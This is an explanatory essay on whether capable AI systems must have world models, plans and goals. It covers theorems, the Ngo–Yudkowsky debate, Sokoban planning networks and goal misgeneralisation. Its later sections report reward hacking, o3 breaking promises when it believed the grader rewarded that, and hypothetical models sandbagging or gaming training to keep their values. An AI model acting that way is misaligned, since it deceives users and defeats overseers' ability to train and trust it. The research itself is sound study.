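If the agent can fully observe its world, bets like those about the door again yield an approximate world model, but the guarantee is weaker than the one Richens and colleagues obtained from a worst-case failure rate. As the goals get longer, Nayebi's bound on the average error falls only to about the size of the average regret. This makes sense because an agent with an average regret of 0.05 might know nothing about a small part of its world.

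Cifuentes also allows random choices but still uses the worst-case failure rate, which must be below 0.5. An agent that tosses a coin to decide which arm to raise always does at least half as well as the best possible agent, so a failure rate of 0.5 is no evidence that an agent knows anything about the door.

### Why an agent needs memory

An agent that can't see everything may have to remember what it saw earlier. Suppose a robot is in one of two identical-looking corridors. There is a 90% chance of a charger behind the door in the east corridor and a 10% chance in the west one. If the robot doesn't remember which way it came, it must bet on a charger equally often in both. Betting on a charger more often helps in the east corridor as much as it hurts in the west, so the robot's regret, averaged over the two corridors, will be 0.44 whatever it does.

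Nayebi proves a general version of this result. If two histories end with the same observation but warrant confident bets in opposite directions, an agent whose memory doesn't distinguish the histories can't have low regret on both bets. An agent that does well at many such bets must therefore have what Nayebi calls belief-like memory, a record of the past that preserves the differences the agent needs to predict what will happen.

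These bets don't reveal exactly what the agent expects, since it will bet on a charger whether it thinks the chance is 60% or 90%. Nayebi shows that we can find out by asking it to choose between betting on the charger and entering a lottery with known odds, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern's method of measuring utility. With ten lotteries at evenly spaced odds, a perfect agent's choices reveal the probability to within 5 percentage points.

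The same mathematics implies that if the right bet depends on a changing condition that the agent can't currently see, its memory must keep track of that condition whenever it matters. Nayebi compares this to the way emotions influence many kinds of behaviour at once, without claiming that such an agent would feel anything.

Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, consider an agent that has to work in several environments without being told which one it is in. They prove that if two environments require different actions in the same situation, an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories when it reaches that situation. Let ε be the most value the agent loses in either environment compared with the best policy. Let *L* be the value lost by a wrong action in the shared situation, multiplied by the chance of getting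 there and discounted for delay. If *L* is the same in both environments, the difference between the agent's memories, on a scale from 0 to 1, is at least:

1 − 2ε / L

With ε = 0.05 and L = 0.5, this is 0.8, so someone who could read the agent's memory at that point could tell at least 90% of the time which of two equally common environments the agent was in.

They tested this in a small maze called ForkWorld, where a corridor leads to a junction with one arm going up and one going down. The agent is told to reach the end of a particular arm, but in one of the two environments its up and down controls are swapped. It can find out which environment it is in only by trying a control. The table shows how often agents succeeded, averaged over eight training runs.

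| Agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No memory | 19% |
| Sees the last three steps | 88% |
| Learned memory of states | 75% |
| Learned memory of states and actions | 78% |
| No memory, but knows whether the controls are swapped | 100% |
| Learned memory, and knows whether the controls are swapped | 78% |

The agent without memory did worse than guessing, which would have succeeded half the time, so missing information doesn't fully explain its failures. Yamin and colleagues attribute the poor result to conflicting training signals, which often left the agent hesitating at the junction. Training difficulties probably also explain much of the failure of agents with learned memory, since their success rate didn't exceed 78% even when they knew whether the controls were swapped.

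The information the agents stored is more direct evidence for the theorem. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell from an agent's internal activity whether its controls were swapped. On the first visit to the junction, before any agent could have known whether they were, the classifier did no better than chance for any agent tested. After an agent had tried an arm and come back, the classifier was right at least 97% of the time for agents with memory and 50% for the agent without it.

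Yamin and colleagues also prove that such a memory can contain a model of what each action would do next, if the memory is good enough to estimate the value of every action for a special set of goals. They choose these goals so that the values reveal the probabilities of the next state, so the assumption is already close to the conclusion. In ForkWorld, a program that read one agent's learned memory mispredicted the next position at the junction 17% of the time, compared with 46% for a program that always guessed the most common position.

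### Containing a model and using it

We can use the point at which the robot switches arms to work out how often the stiff door opens, but the robot may have learned only which arm to raise for each goal. Similarly, a clerk can charge customers from an insurer's price list without thinking about crashes, even though an observer could use the list to estimate how often different drivers crash.

Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that the agent's policy encodes a world model, not that the agent uses it to plan. The theorem therefore doesn't solve the agent structure problem, which asks whether a capable system must contain a world model and a search process. It also doesn't quite refute the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can arise without explicit representations because the world is its own best model. A capable agent must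 have the information in a world model, but it may not store that information in any form Brooks would have called a representation.

The gap is especially clear in Cifuentes's version of the theorem for agents that can't see which state they are in. His goals have no deadline, so after raising the correct arm, a robot can wander at random until it has pushed the door often enough. It has to judge which result is more likely, but it doesn't have to plan a route. It can even achieve its goal without knowing it. Cifuentes cautions that his result might not hold if agents also had to be quick.

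Limited memory is still some reason to expect a capable agent to use a model. The chance that the door opens determines the best choice in all 51 bets about fifty pushes, so an agent with limited memory may do better to store that one number than the 51 answers. But this argument depends on efficiency, which these theorems don't require. Researchers can test whether a particular system uses its model by changing how the system represents the world and checking whether its behaviour changes to match.

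### Goals that come from outside

In the theorems about goals and bets, someone else gives the agent its task. The results therefore show what an agent must know to do what it is asked, but not whether it has goals of its own. Two robots could know the same things about the door and be equally good at every task, but when they had no task, one would recharge and the other would try to leave the building.

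This makes the theorems more relevant to some of Ngo's six abilities than to others. An agent needs predictions to compare plans by their outcomes, and the theorems show that a broadly competent agent has the information to make those predictions. They also support adding memory to the list. But they don't show that an agent prefers some outcomes to others when nobody has given it a task.

The theorems also assume that the agent tries to succeed. A system with its own goals might deliberately do badly at some of the tasks it is given. Its high failure rate would then make the guarantees useless even if it had an excellent world model, so poor performance is not evidence that a system lacks one.

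### What the tasks leave out

An agent needs to know only what makes a difference to its tasks. *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment* (2026) finds that an optimal policy for a single reward function contains n log m bits of information about the world, where the world has n states and m actions available in each. For 20 states and five actions, this is about 46 bits. A full model of such a world can require 1,900 separate probabilities, so an agent with only one goal may know very little about how its world works.

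Nayebi likewise emphasises that the range of tasks determines what an agent must represent. A warehouse robot that handles thousands of different deliveries may need a detailed model of shelves and lifts, but the theorems give no reason to expect it to model the staff's beliefs if none of the deliveries depends on them.

Even an agent that can achieve any goal in its environment may not know why things happen there. Richens and colleagues point out that it can predict the results of its actions without knowing which of two simultaneous changes caused the other. It would need to know this to adapt to changes to its environment, such as the second drug in Bellot and colleagues' medical example. An agent may also know that two treatments each cure 70% of patients without knowing whether they cure the same patients, and Nayebi proves that perfect performance on the bets would not reveal this.

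The theorems that recover a complete world model also assume that the agent can get from any state to any other. This lets the robot keep returning to the door but rules out anything irreversible. The proof would not apply if the robot could break down for good or someone could switch it off permanently, because no action would bring it back. The theorems therefore don't show that a capable agent must know what would permanently stop it from working, although it would need to know this to protect itself.

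## Whether training produces these abilities

The theorems about competent agents apply to any system that does well enough at many tasks, however it came to do so. To forecast future AI systems, we also need to know which abilities a given kind of training will produce. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo argues that the six abilities on his list won't arise unless training selects for them. Training selects for an ability when systems that have it score higher than systems that lack it. If Ngo is right, people could build an extremely intelligent system that is hardly agentic.

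### Intelligence without agency

Ngo's argument has three premises:

1. Understanding the world and acting on it in pursuit of goals require different abilities.
2. The abilities of an agent develop only if training selects for them, and do not simply emerge from high intelligence.
3. Some kinds of training, such as training a system to answer questions, may reward understanding without rewarding agency.

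He concludes that a system might learn to answer questions no human can answer while having none of the six abilities.

His example of intelligence without agency is the human visual system. It recognizes patterns of light as objects, such as a cup on a table, which is very useful but isn't very goal-directed in its own right. The best language models of 2020 were another example, since they could answer a wide range of questions after learning mainly to predict text.

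Ngo also appeals to Moravec's paradox, the observation that the mental skills people find hardest are often the easiest for AI, and vice versa. For example, computers beat the world chess champion long before a robot could fold laundry. Ngo infers that an AI system that does scientific research may be easier to build than one with goals and desires, which are more deeply ingrained in human thinking. Evolution selected our ancestors for using what they understood to improve their situation, so understanding the world and changing it seem inseparable to us, but they may be separable in a machine.

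The paradox is a good reason to distrust our intuitions about which abilities go together. It is weaker evidence that goal pursuit is hard to build, because the standard examples are perception and movement, and pursuing a goal may be quite unlike either.

Ngo doesn't think selection for these abilities has to be precise. He expects very intelligent systems to acquire the abilities of an agent more easily than less intelligent ones. He also points out that some people want to influence the world centuries from now, although evolution never selected for caring about such distant events. So once training has produced a limited version of an ability, that ability can extend well beyond what training rewarded.

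### Pressures towards agency

Whether AI systems stay unagentic also depends on how developers train them, and Ngo names several pressures that could make them more agentic. Humans developed general intelligence because they had to achieve their goals in an open-ended environment. Developers might imitate this by training a system in a complex simulated world or through very long conversations. A system that considers the distant effects of its actions will usually do better in such training, so the training would select for planning and scale.

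Competition could strengthen this effect. A system with rivals has to change its plans when they interfere, and it gains from considering more plans, over a longer period, than they do. But Ngo thinks the overall effect of many agents interacting is very hard to predict. Interaction among humans also led to altruism, some of which has little to do with consequences.

Developers also have an economic incentive to build agentic systems, because the broader a system's job, the more valuable it is for the system to find its own ways of doing it. For example, a system that wants to help its users understand the world might notice that someone has asked the wrong question, while one that is only good at giving accurate answers would answer it. If several kinds of training could produce AGI, Ngo expects developers to prefer whichever produces the most agentic systems, at least until the risks become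 serious. Finally, a system that can modify itself has a reason to make itself more agentic, because this would help it achieve its goals.

### Yudkowsky's stronger view

Ngo and Yudkowsky debated the question in writing in September 2021. Ngo proposed a test case in which developers train an AI system to prove mathematical theorems. He thought the system could become far better than any human at this without acquiring goals about the real world.

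Yudkowsky replied that people who don't know what proving theorems involves will underestimate how much it has in common with other tasks. Mathematicians also pursue goals, such as when they prove a small theorem as a step towards a larger one. They reuse reasoning that evolved for chipping hand axes and dealing with other people. He compared Ngo's proposal to building a system that drives red cars very well but can't drive blue ones. Developers might train it to refuse to drive blue cars, but it would still be able to drive them.

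He nevertheless thought theorem-proving was one of the easier tasks to separate from agency. A simple outer program could direct the search for a proof while a network suggested promising steps, and the combination might be superhuman without being agentic. He worried more about science, because a scientist has to form hypotheses about the real world and then look for an experiment whose result will depend on which one is true. That search already involves choosing actions by their consequences.

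Ngo then asked why a planning system couldn't produce plans the way the visual cortex recognises objects, without pursuing anything. Yudkowsky answered that a plan is a path through time to an outcome, so any system that finds good plans is selecting for outcomes. He said planning is consequentialist because of "the work you're trying to do", not because of the system doing it.

Ngo distinguished a system that writes a plan for whatever situation someone describes from one that tries to achieve goals in its own situation. Yudkowsky accepted the distinction and thought the first system would be somewhat safer. But it would become very dangerous, without any internal change, if someone described the real world to it and carried out its plans. *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* similarly argues that the difficulty lies in the search for powerful plans, not in the AI system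 that acts on them.

This is a strong argument that a system can be dangerous without goals of its own. But whether it has such goals still matters for predicting its behaviour. A planner that only responds to descriptions has no reason to stop an engineer from switching it off between requests, whereas an agent with its own unfinished project might have one.

### Whether one ability brings the others

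Yudkowsky also argued that a hard problem contains many smaller problems. Training could in principle find a separate solution to each, but he expects that it will often find a general method that works for all of them first. He thinks this happened in human evolution. Natural selection favored people who were good at making tools and outwitting each other, and people with the resulting brains later built nuclear power stations, even though building them had never helped their ancestors reproduce.

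Ngo replied that human evolution was unusual in two ways. Genes can't hold everything that parents have learned, so each child has to learn it again, which favours general learning. People also had to spend their time surviving rather than solving mathematics problems. Yudkowsky agreed on both points. Ngo expected a neural network trained only on mathematics to be less agentic than a person of similar intelligence, because it would face neither pressure.

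Ngo gave the example of an AI system that learns to run scientific experiments lasting a few hours or days. It might reason brilliantly over that period but forget what it was doing after a week, because nothing in its training rewarded long-term memory. He thought it might also lack self-awareness if training didn't reward it, because training would be unlikely to produce it by accident. Yudkowsky recalled a language model that was trained on passages of about 380 tokens (words or parts of words) and could then use about 4,000. Ngo wasn't surprised by this tenfold increase, but Yudkowsky wouldn't have been surprised by a hundredfold one, which would extend a span of one day to more than three months.

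They also disagreed about what the visual cortex shows. Yudkowsky pointed out that no animal consists of a visual cortex alone. In his account, missing a mouse causes small adjustments all over a cat's brain. Many of the cat's later reactions then help it catch mice, even if none of them involves a search. If missing the mouse doesn't change the visual cortex, it isn't part of this process. This account fits Ngo's claim about selection quite well, because it makes goal pursuit depend on which parts of a system receive feedback about outcomes.

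After the debate, Ngo explained human success differently in *Ngo's view on alignment difficulty*. Human and chimpanzee brains are very similar, and the two species separated quite recently, so he doubted that humans had acquired a fundamentally new way of thinking. He suggested that chimpanzees already have considerable general intelligence, but that evolution never adapted it for technology, because they had no culture in which knowledge could accumulate. On this view, a system can be generally intelligent but poor at something its training didn't select for.

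Beth Barnes, who commented on a draft, questioned the analogy because predicting the world and influencing it may have much more in common than living among chimpanzees and doing science. This seems the most important objection to Ngo's view. To predict what will happen if someone presses a button, a system needs much of the knowledge it would need to decide whether to press it. In the other direction, Richens and colleagues proved that an agent that can achieve many goals must have predictive knowledge. But knowledge is only part of agency, and Barnes's point doesn't show that a system good at predictions will choose actions by their outcomes.

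In a second conversation, Ngo asked Yudkowsky what successful predictions his theory had made. Yudkowsky predicted that if developers train a large network until it solves many novel problems, it will tend to value some outcomes more than others, judge how likely different paths are to lead to them, and combine the two when it allocates resources. Ngo wanted a prediction that had already come true. Yudkowsky said that humans and natural selection were the only two major examples of general optimisation, so people mostly had to judge a theory by facts they already knew. Ngo thought this made the lack of successful predictions more worrying.

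AI's later progress in mathematics doesn't show which of them was right. Ngo expected AI to become superhuman at proving theorems, programming and many kinds of science while being less general than people had assumed was necessary. Yudkowsky said he was comfortable with the idea of an AI proving the Riemann hypothesis before any catastrophe. Both views therefore allowed for AI that proves famous theorems. The leading language models can now do advanced mathematics and also work as agents, so their success doesn't show whether developers could have produced the mathematical ability without also producing agents.

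### A network that learned to plan

Researchers can test part of the disagreement by looking for a particular ability inside smaller networks. Ngo predicted that an AGI trained without an explicit model of the world would end up planning with an implicit one anyway. Two groups have found something like this in networks that play Sokoban.

In Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a grid of walls until each box is on a target. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The networks learned by model-free reinforcement learning, in which programmers supply neither a model of how the game works nor a procedure for planning. But the design, which Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019, does let the network repeat its computation, running through its three layers three times before each move.

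In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues trained such a network on 250 million moves in puzzles with four boxes. They said the network would count as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions.

They looked for the plans using linear probes, simple classifiers that compute weighted sums of a network's internal numbers. For each square of the grid, one probe predicted whether a box would later leave that square and in which direction, and another predicted whether the player would step onto it and from where. Each probe had only 160 adjustable numbers, so it had little capacity to work out a solution itself. The probes did far better than similar ones that were given only the puzzle. Together, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to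 targets.

As the network ran, it extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. In one puzzle, its first plan sent a box down a short corridor, which would have blocked the way to another box. After a few more rounds of computation, the plan switched to a longer route that left the corridor clear.

Bush and colleagues also built 200 puzzles in which the obvious first push permanently blocks a corridor. The network solved none of them when it had to move immediately, but it solved the vast majority when they made it wait several steps first. The puzzle didn't change while the network waited, so the improvement must have come from its internal computation.

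A probe might detect a plan that has no effect on what the network does. To rule this out, the researchers added the patterns they had found to the network's internal state. The added patterns marked the short route as one the network would never take and pointed it towards a longer one. An attempt counted as successful only if the network then solved the puzzle by the longer route. For comparison, the researchers repeated this with random patterns of similar size.

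| Layer changed | Player takes the long route | Player, random pattern | Box takes the long route | Box, random pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often in some cases, and their success varied a lot between patterns. But the gap is large, especially in the third layer, and is strong evidence that the plans help determine the network's moves.

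The researchers also examined copies of the network saved after every million moves for the first 50 million moves of training. The internal plans became easier to detect during the same period that the network began to solve more puzzles when given extra time. The network couldn't plan at the start of training, and it acquired most of this ability early on.

### How the network finds a route

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) worked out much of the mechanism in a separately trained network of the same design. The network's internal state consists of 96 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the puzzle. They found that 59 of these channels store the plan. In a channel for "box moves right", for example, a high number at a square means that a box reaching it will go right.

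When the researchers erased the information these 59 plan channels stored from one step to the next, the share of puzzles the network solved fell by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still lowered it by 41.3%, so the number of channels doesn't fully explain the difference. When the researchers changed the plan channels for the player and the boxes to make the network take a different move, it took that move 88.1% of the time.

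The network builds a route in steps:

1. It marks possible first moves next to boxes and possible last moves next to targets.
2. Learned weights copy each mark to the next square in the same direction, or turn the route if it can't continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along a route and erase it.
4. Where two routes for a box conflict, the one with the higher numbers suppresses the other.

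The weights that extend a route encode where a box will be after a push, so the network has learned part of a model of the game. This is a very small-scale version of the implicit model that Ngo predicted. The researchers found the same kinds of weights in four other networks they had trained independently.

Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that agentic mesa-optimisers exist, meaning trained systems that act by searching internally for ways to achieve an objective. The network does search, but its objective is only partly explicit. It loses 0.1 points for every move in training, and it generally takes the shorter of two routes, but its plan channels don't encode a route's length. It chooses shorter routes because they are the first to connect a box to a target. The researchers used this to make the network choose a longer route. Someone who looked only for a stored objective would therefore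 have missed the preference for short routes, which supports Ngo's complaint that "explicitly represented" is hard to apply.

### What Sokoban selects for

Looking ahead helps in these puzzles because one careless push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The results therefore support the claim that training produces planning when planning raises the score. They don't test whether planning would appear in a system when it doesn't help.

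They also suggest that the six abilities needn't develop together. The network plans, rejects routes that won't work, and can change its plan when walls appear or disappear. But it has little self-awareness, and it formed plans for the boxes even in puzzles from which the researchers had removed the player. Its goals don't extend beyond the puzzle, though Taufeeque and colleagues got it to solve a 40-by-40 puzzle after training on 10-by-10 ones, but only by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as strong.

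Yudkowsky could accept all of this, because his claim concerns problems much harder and more varied than Sokoban. He agreed during the debate that AI systems already outperformed people at some tasks without being able to search generally enough to threaten anyone. The network's design also made planning easier to learn, because its internal grids match the puzzle's layout. Bush and colleagues found evidence of planning in another kind of network and preliminary evidence in a simple version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic network would learn to plan in a generic environment.

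### Language models since 2020

In 2020, Ngo could imagine language models becoming more and more capable through training on text and examples alone. Developers now add reinforcement learning on tasks that can take hundreds of steps, such as repairing a large program. Companies offer the resulting models as agents that use computers and work for hours with little supervision. The economic pressure Ngo described has led developers to build such agents, as he expected.

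This weakens the case for expecting advanced AI to be unagentic, even if Ngo was right that agency needs selection. Long tasks reward a system for planning, trying another approach when one fails, and remembering what it set out to do. They reward self-awareness less, unless the system has to account for its own limits or the effects of its earlier actions. They reward attention to future outcomes only up to the end of the task.

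In his 2021 write-up, Ngo distinguished reinforcement learning on bounded tasks from reinforcement learning in open-ended environments, and thought most of the danger came from the open-ended kind. He expected that kind to take a long time, because feedback from long real-world projects is slow and rich artificial environments are hard to build. Yudkowsky doubted that environments would hold developers back, since setting a hard problem is usually easier than solving it. Training on long computer tasks falls between Ngo's two categories. Each task has an end, but a system that can handle many kinds of long task needs many of the abilities an open-ended environment would require.

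The evidence about what this training adds is less direct for language models than for the Sokoban network. Bush and colleagues point to DeepSeek-R1, whose reasoning abilities come mainly from reinforcement learning. It sometimes stops partway through a solution, identifies a mistake and starts again, much as the Sokoban network abandons a blocked route. This looks like flexibility, and training on final answers should reward it, since a model that corrects its mistakes gets more answers right.

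But before reinforcement learning, a language model has already been trained on many descriptions of people making plans and changing their minds. Reinforcement learning may teach it to plan, or may only make it use an ability it already had. Comparing scores before and after reinforcement learning can't distinguish these possibilities, since the earlier model may fail only because it misinterprets the task. The Sokoban researchers avoided this problem by looking for plans inside each saved copy of the network.

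Researchers could test Ngo's claim more fairly by training some copies of one language model to answer short questions and others to complete long projects. Both groups would use the same amount of computing power and train until they did equally well on a separate test of knowledge. If agency needs selection, only the copies trained on long projects should become much better at planning and persistence. If Yudkowsky is right, the copies trained on short questions should also improve at these once the questions become hard enough.

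## How training shapes the content of goals

Two systems can plan equally well but pursue different goals, so predicting a system's goals also requires knowing how training affects them. Ngo thinks that how training shapes goals depends largely on the concepts the system has.

### Goals made of concepts

In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo suggests describing a system's goals in terms of the system's own concepts, rather than as utility functions over states of the world. These concepts may refer to outcomes, such as a clean kitchen, to rules, such as never lying, or to the system's own thinking. For example, someone who wants to be cooperative often thinks about how to act or make decisions as well as about results. Ngo includes unconscious concepts, because people can't fully examine their own.

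Shimi asked whether such a goal is still a utility function, but one that gives the same value to states the system's concepts don't distinguish. A robot that thinks only in terms of "tidy" and "untidy" would then value all tidy rooms equally. Ngo liked the part about concepts but doubted it would always fit, since some goals are rules. He also worried that talk of utility functions gives "an illusion of mathematical transparency". Shimi also suggested writing goals in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time. It can express "reach one of these states" and also "never enter this state", which works like a rule. But he noticed it can't express a preference for one state over another.

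In Ngo's example, a system earns reward for solving mathematics problems. The system might represent its successes as "the problem is solved" or as "I worked out the answer", and the reward can't determine which concept its goal will use. Ngo therefore denies that developers can simply give an AI system the goal of settling the Riemann hypothesis, independently of the circumstances in which the system learns that goal.

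### From small tasks to large goals

Developers can't train a system on thousands of tasks that each last for decades, so training won't directly select for goals on that scale. Ngo expects goals learned on small tasks to extend to larger ones anyway, and he describes several ways this could happen.

A system might transfer its attitudes from objects in a simulation to similar objects in the real world. Ngo asks the reader to imagine learning that their whole life had been a simulation, then stepping out into a real world much like it. They would probably still want good food and fulfilling relationships. A goal could also extend to a larger scale than in training, depending on how it is framed. A system that always earned reward for gathering resources might come to want as many resources as possible. If there were only ever twenty coins to gather in training, it would behave there just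 like a system that wanted only those coins. Systems trained by competing in a small game might keep trying to outdo each other when they had far more power.

Developers also have a reason to encourage large-scale goals. An AI system that runs a company has to choose actions based on their effects around the world over years or decades, and Ngo expects researchers to aim for systems that can and will do this.

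But a goal can stay tied to the context in which it makes sense. Ngo's coffee drinker, who orders one coffee instead of ten, may try the café next door if the first is closed, but she won't start a coffee company. Ngo thinks of large-scale goals as having a mental tag to ignore context. Some people have goals like this, but others have hardly any, and he sees no reason why an AI system couldn't be like the second group.

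He also suggests that training may give systems the common sense to recognise a goal's implicit limits. A system that learns to follow instructions will do well only if it understands what people mean by them. One reader objected that people launch rockets even though evolution never trained them to, so a system might also seek influence in ways that its training never allowed. Ngo replied that he wasn't sure what goals training would produce, but that a goal with limits seemed more natural for jobs such as managing a particular factory.

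The argument from common sense is incomplete, because a system can understand a limit without caring about it, just as a con artist understands what his customers expect. Training gives a system a reason to respect an implicit limit only if breaking the limit sometimes lowers its reward. A system that never has the chance to take over a computer during training won't have its reward lowered for wanting to.

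### The coin experiment

In 2022, Langosco and colleagues published an experiment that became a standard example of goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. They trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran competently to the end.

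The test showed that the agent wasn't pursuing the coin, but it didn't fully identify what the agent was pursuing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the agent as going to the coin's original location, while Højmark and colleagues describe it as having learned to run to the right. Both descriptions fit the result, and distinguishing them would require another test, such as a level where the original location is on the left.

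*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses the term "goal-environment ambiguity" for cases where two goals lead to the same behaviour in training but different behaviour elsewhere. It proves that training under this ambiguity can produce an agent that pursues the wrong goal in new situations. The proof applies to any kind of agent, but it does not establish which goal the agent will acquire.

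Language models can make the same kind of mistake. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for answering multiple-choice questions correctly. In the biased part of its training, the correct answer was always A, and the model learned to pick whichever answer was in that position. The reward was accurate for every one of these questions, so checking it for errors would not have revealed the problem.

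### Predicting preferences from a training history

In all these examples, people explained a system's goal after seeing it go wrong. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tried to predict what agents would pursue in new settings from their training. The agents moved through small mazes towards an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. Some agents trained on one object, and others on one and then another. Some mazes also contained a distractor, an object that earned no reward.

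Brown and Young then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They tested 276 pairs of objects, running each pair 100 times. Training had never required the agents to choose consistently between such pairs, but they mostly did. When Brown and Young scored each object using three quarters of the pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object was reached first more often in 90% of the remaining pairs. This is a looser form of the consistency that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms require.

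The agents' choices generally depended more on shape than on colour. Preferences from the first stage of training persisted through the second, even for features that no longer earned reward.

To explain these patterns, Brown and Young model an agent's attraction to an object as the sum of its attractions to the object's features. Training on an object raises its total value to a fixed level V. In the simplest version of their model, without distractors, the attraction to feature *i* of the object changes by:

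(V − v) × s_i² / Σ s_j²

Here *v* is the object's value before this stage of training, s_i measures how easily the agent learns about feature *i*, and the sum covers all the object's features. As an invented example, suppose V is 5, all attractions start at zero, and shape receives four times as much of each increase as colour does.

| Training | Attraction to red | Attraction to crosses | Attraction to rings |
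|---|---|---|---|
| Red crosses | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Red crosses, then red rings | 1.8 | 4 | 3.2 |
| Red rings only | 1 | 0 | 4 |

After learning to reach red crosses, the agent already values a red ring at 1 because it is red. Training on red rings therefore needs to add only 4, of which 0.8 goes to red and 3.2 to rings. The agent ends up more attracted to red, and less attracted to rings, than one that trained only on red rings. Brown and Young found both effects in their real agents. An old goal can also survive later training. Offered a black cross and a black ring, the agent would choose the cross about 70% of the time, even though it trained on rings most recently. If the two stages were swapped, it would prefer the ring.

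The full model also allows training on one feature to affect the agent's attraction to another. It uses a single set of 57 numbers for all 298 agents, whose networks each have 4.8 million weights. It predicted the agents' choices better than the simpler versions Brown and Young tried, including one based only on the last stage of training. When they fitted it only to agents with one stage of training, it still predicted the preferences of agents with two. A version that left out the order of the stages did almost as well as the full model, so order seems to matter less than which objects the agent trained on.

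These are good predictions about unseen situations, but in a very simple world. Objects in the mazes differed only in colour and shape, so the researchers knew that the agents' preferences would probably depend on those features. They also used one kind of network, trained each agent only once, and assumed that attractions to different features simply add up. This assumption would fail for an agent that liked red crosses but disliked other red things and other crosses.

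Early preferences might matter especially if training tends to produce simple policies first. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this, and finds that an agent in a small grid world improved in sudden jumps as its policy became more complex. A system might therefore learn a crude version of its task and keep some preference for it after learning a better one. If so, forecasters would have reason to study a system's early training as well as its final reward.

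Preferences can also persist in language models, but some last much better than others. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models to have preferences, including one for cheese and one for American options, such as American companies, and then gave them more reinforcement learning. In a control condition where the reward opposed neither preference, the models still favoured cheese at least 90% of the time, but their rate of favouring American options ended anywhere between 19% and 89%. Knowing that developers trained a preference into a model is therefore not enough to predict whether the preference will last.

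### Habits without a single goal

A rival view, which takes Carlsmith's idea of messy goal-directedness further, is that trained systems have many context-triggered habits and no single goal that explains them all. In *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, Betley (2026) proposes describing language models by their cognitive patterns, which are computations inside a system that influence its actions. He quotes the example of a robot that grabs trash whenever its trash detector responds to something near the centre of its view.

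A robot with enough habits like picking up the trash it sees might keep a building clean without having the goal of a clean building. If someone shut some trash in a cupboard, a robot with that goal would have a reason to open the door, but a robot with only the habits would do nothing, because it couldn't see the trash.

Brown and Young's results fit this picture quite well. An agent drawn separately to crosses and to red things has no overall aim, but its choices between objects can still look like a consistent ranking. Supporters of the picture also point to people and other animals. Evolution gave people many separate desires, such as those for sugar, company and status, and the strength of each depends on the situation.

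The usual reply is that a system that can reason about its own goals may change them. Suppose a model has a habit of telling users the truth and another of making sure its code passes tests. If it can pass a test only by cheating, the two habits conflict. A model that notices this conflict might decide which habit it cares about more and apply that decision everywhere. This pressure towards consistency, which Grace described, could turn a collection of habits into something more like a single goal.

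A system that reflects on its goals has to judge them by what it already cares about. Many people would refuse a pill that made them pursue one simple goal for the rest of their lives, because they would stop caring about nearly everything they now value. An AI system might similarly resolve the worst conflicts among its goals and keep a wide range of values. Systems with one overriding goal could still arise, because a system that refused to adopt such a goal could build another system that had one.

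Reflection would make goals harder to predict from training. Ngo notes that even human reasoning can lead to extreme and unpredictable conclusions, as the history of philosophy shows. He hopes developers can instil basic values that guide a system's reasoning in safe directions. A system that understood its training could also influence which of its values the training strengthened. For example, if it wanted to keep its habit of helping people, it might try hard only on tasks where helping earned reward. It would then earn less reward overall, so a forecaster who assumed that training always favours the highest-scoring behaviour would predict its behaviour wrongly.

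### Learning to please the grader

Working out what its grader rewards could be a useful habit for a model in almost any training environment. Højmark and colleagues call this reward-seeking, and define it as the extent to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model can earn high reward without being a reward-seeker, just as a child can do well at school out of interest in the subjects.

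In the experiment with the broken promise, invented documents taught a late version of o3 what the grader supposedly rewarded, and the model mostly did whatever that was. The same test was also run on a version from earlier in training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards finishing tasks | Broke the promise after learning that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
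| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two conditions grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The model became much more dishonest when it believed dishonesty would earn reward, and more honest when it believed honesty would. A developer who tested only the second condition might have concluded that training was improving the model's character.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to put text in single or double quotation marks. One copy of the model learned that the grader preferred double marks and users preferred single ones, while another learned the opposite. The researchers then calculated:

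grader gap = rate when the grader prefers double marks − rate when the grader prefers single marks

Both rates measure how often a copy uses double marks. If the first copy used them 70% of the time and the second 30%, the grader gap would be 40 percentage points.

The documents had to give the grader and users opposite preferences because models otherwise infer one party's preferences from another's. In a preliminary test, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that European law favored a certain style. It reasoned that the leadership must support European law, so it adopted the style.

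On average across 14 coding tests, o3 became more likely to side with the grader during training. Its preferences between users, OpenAI's leadership and an invented European law changed comparatively little, so the model wasn't just becoming more responsive to everyone. The researchers also tested the method on three copies of another OpenAI model, gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please users, the grader or the leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trying to please.

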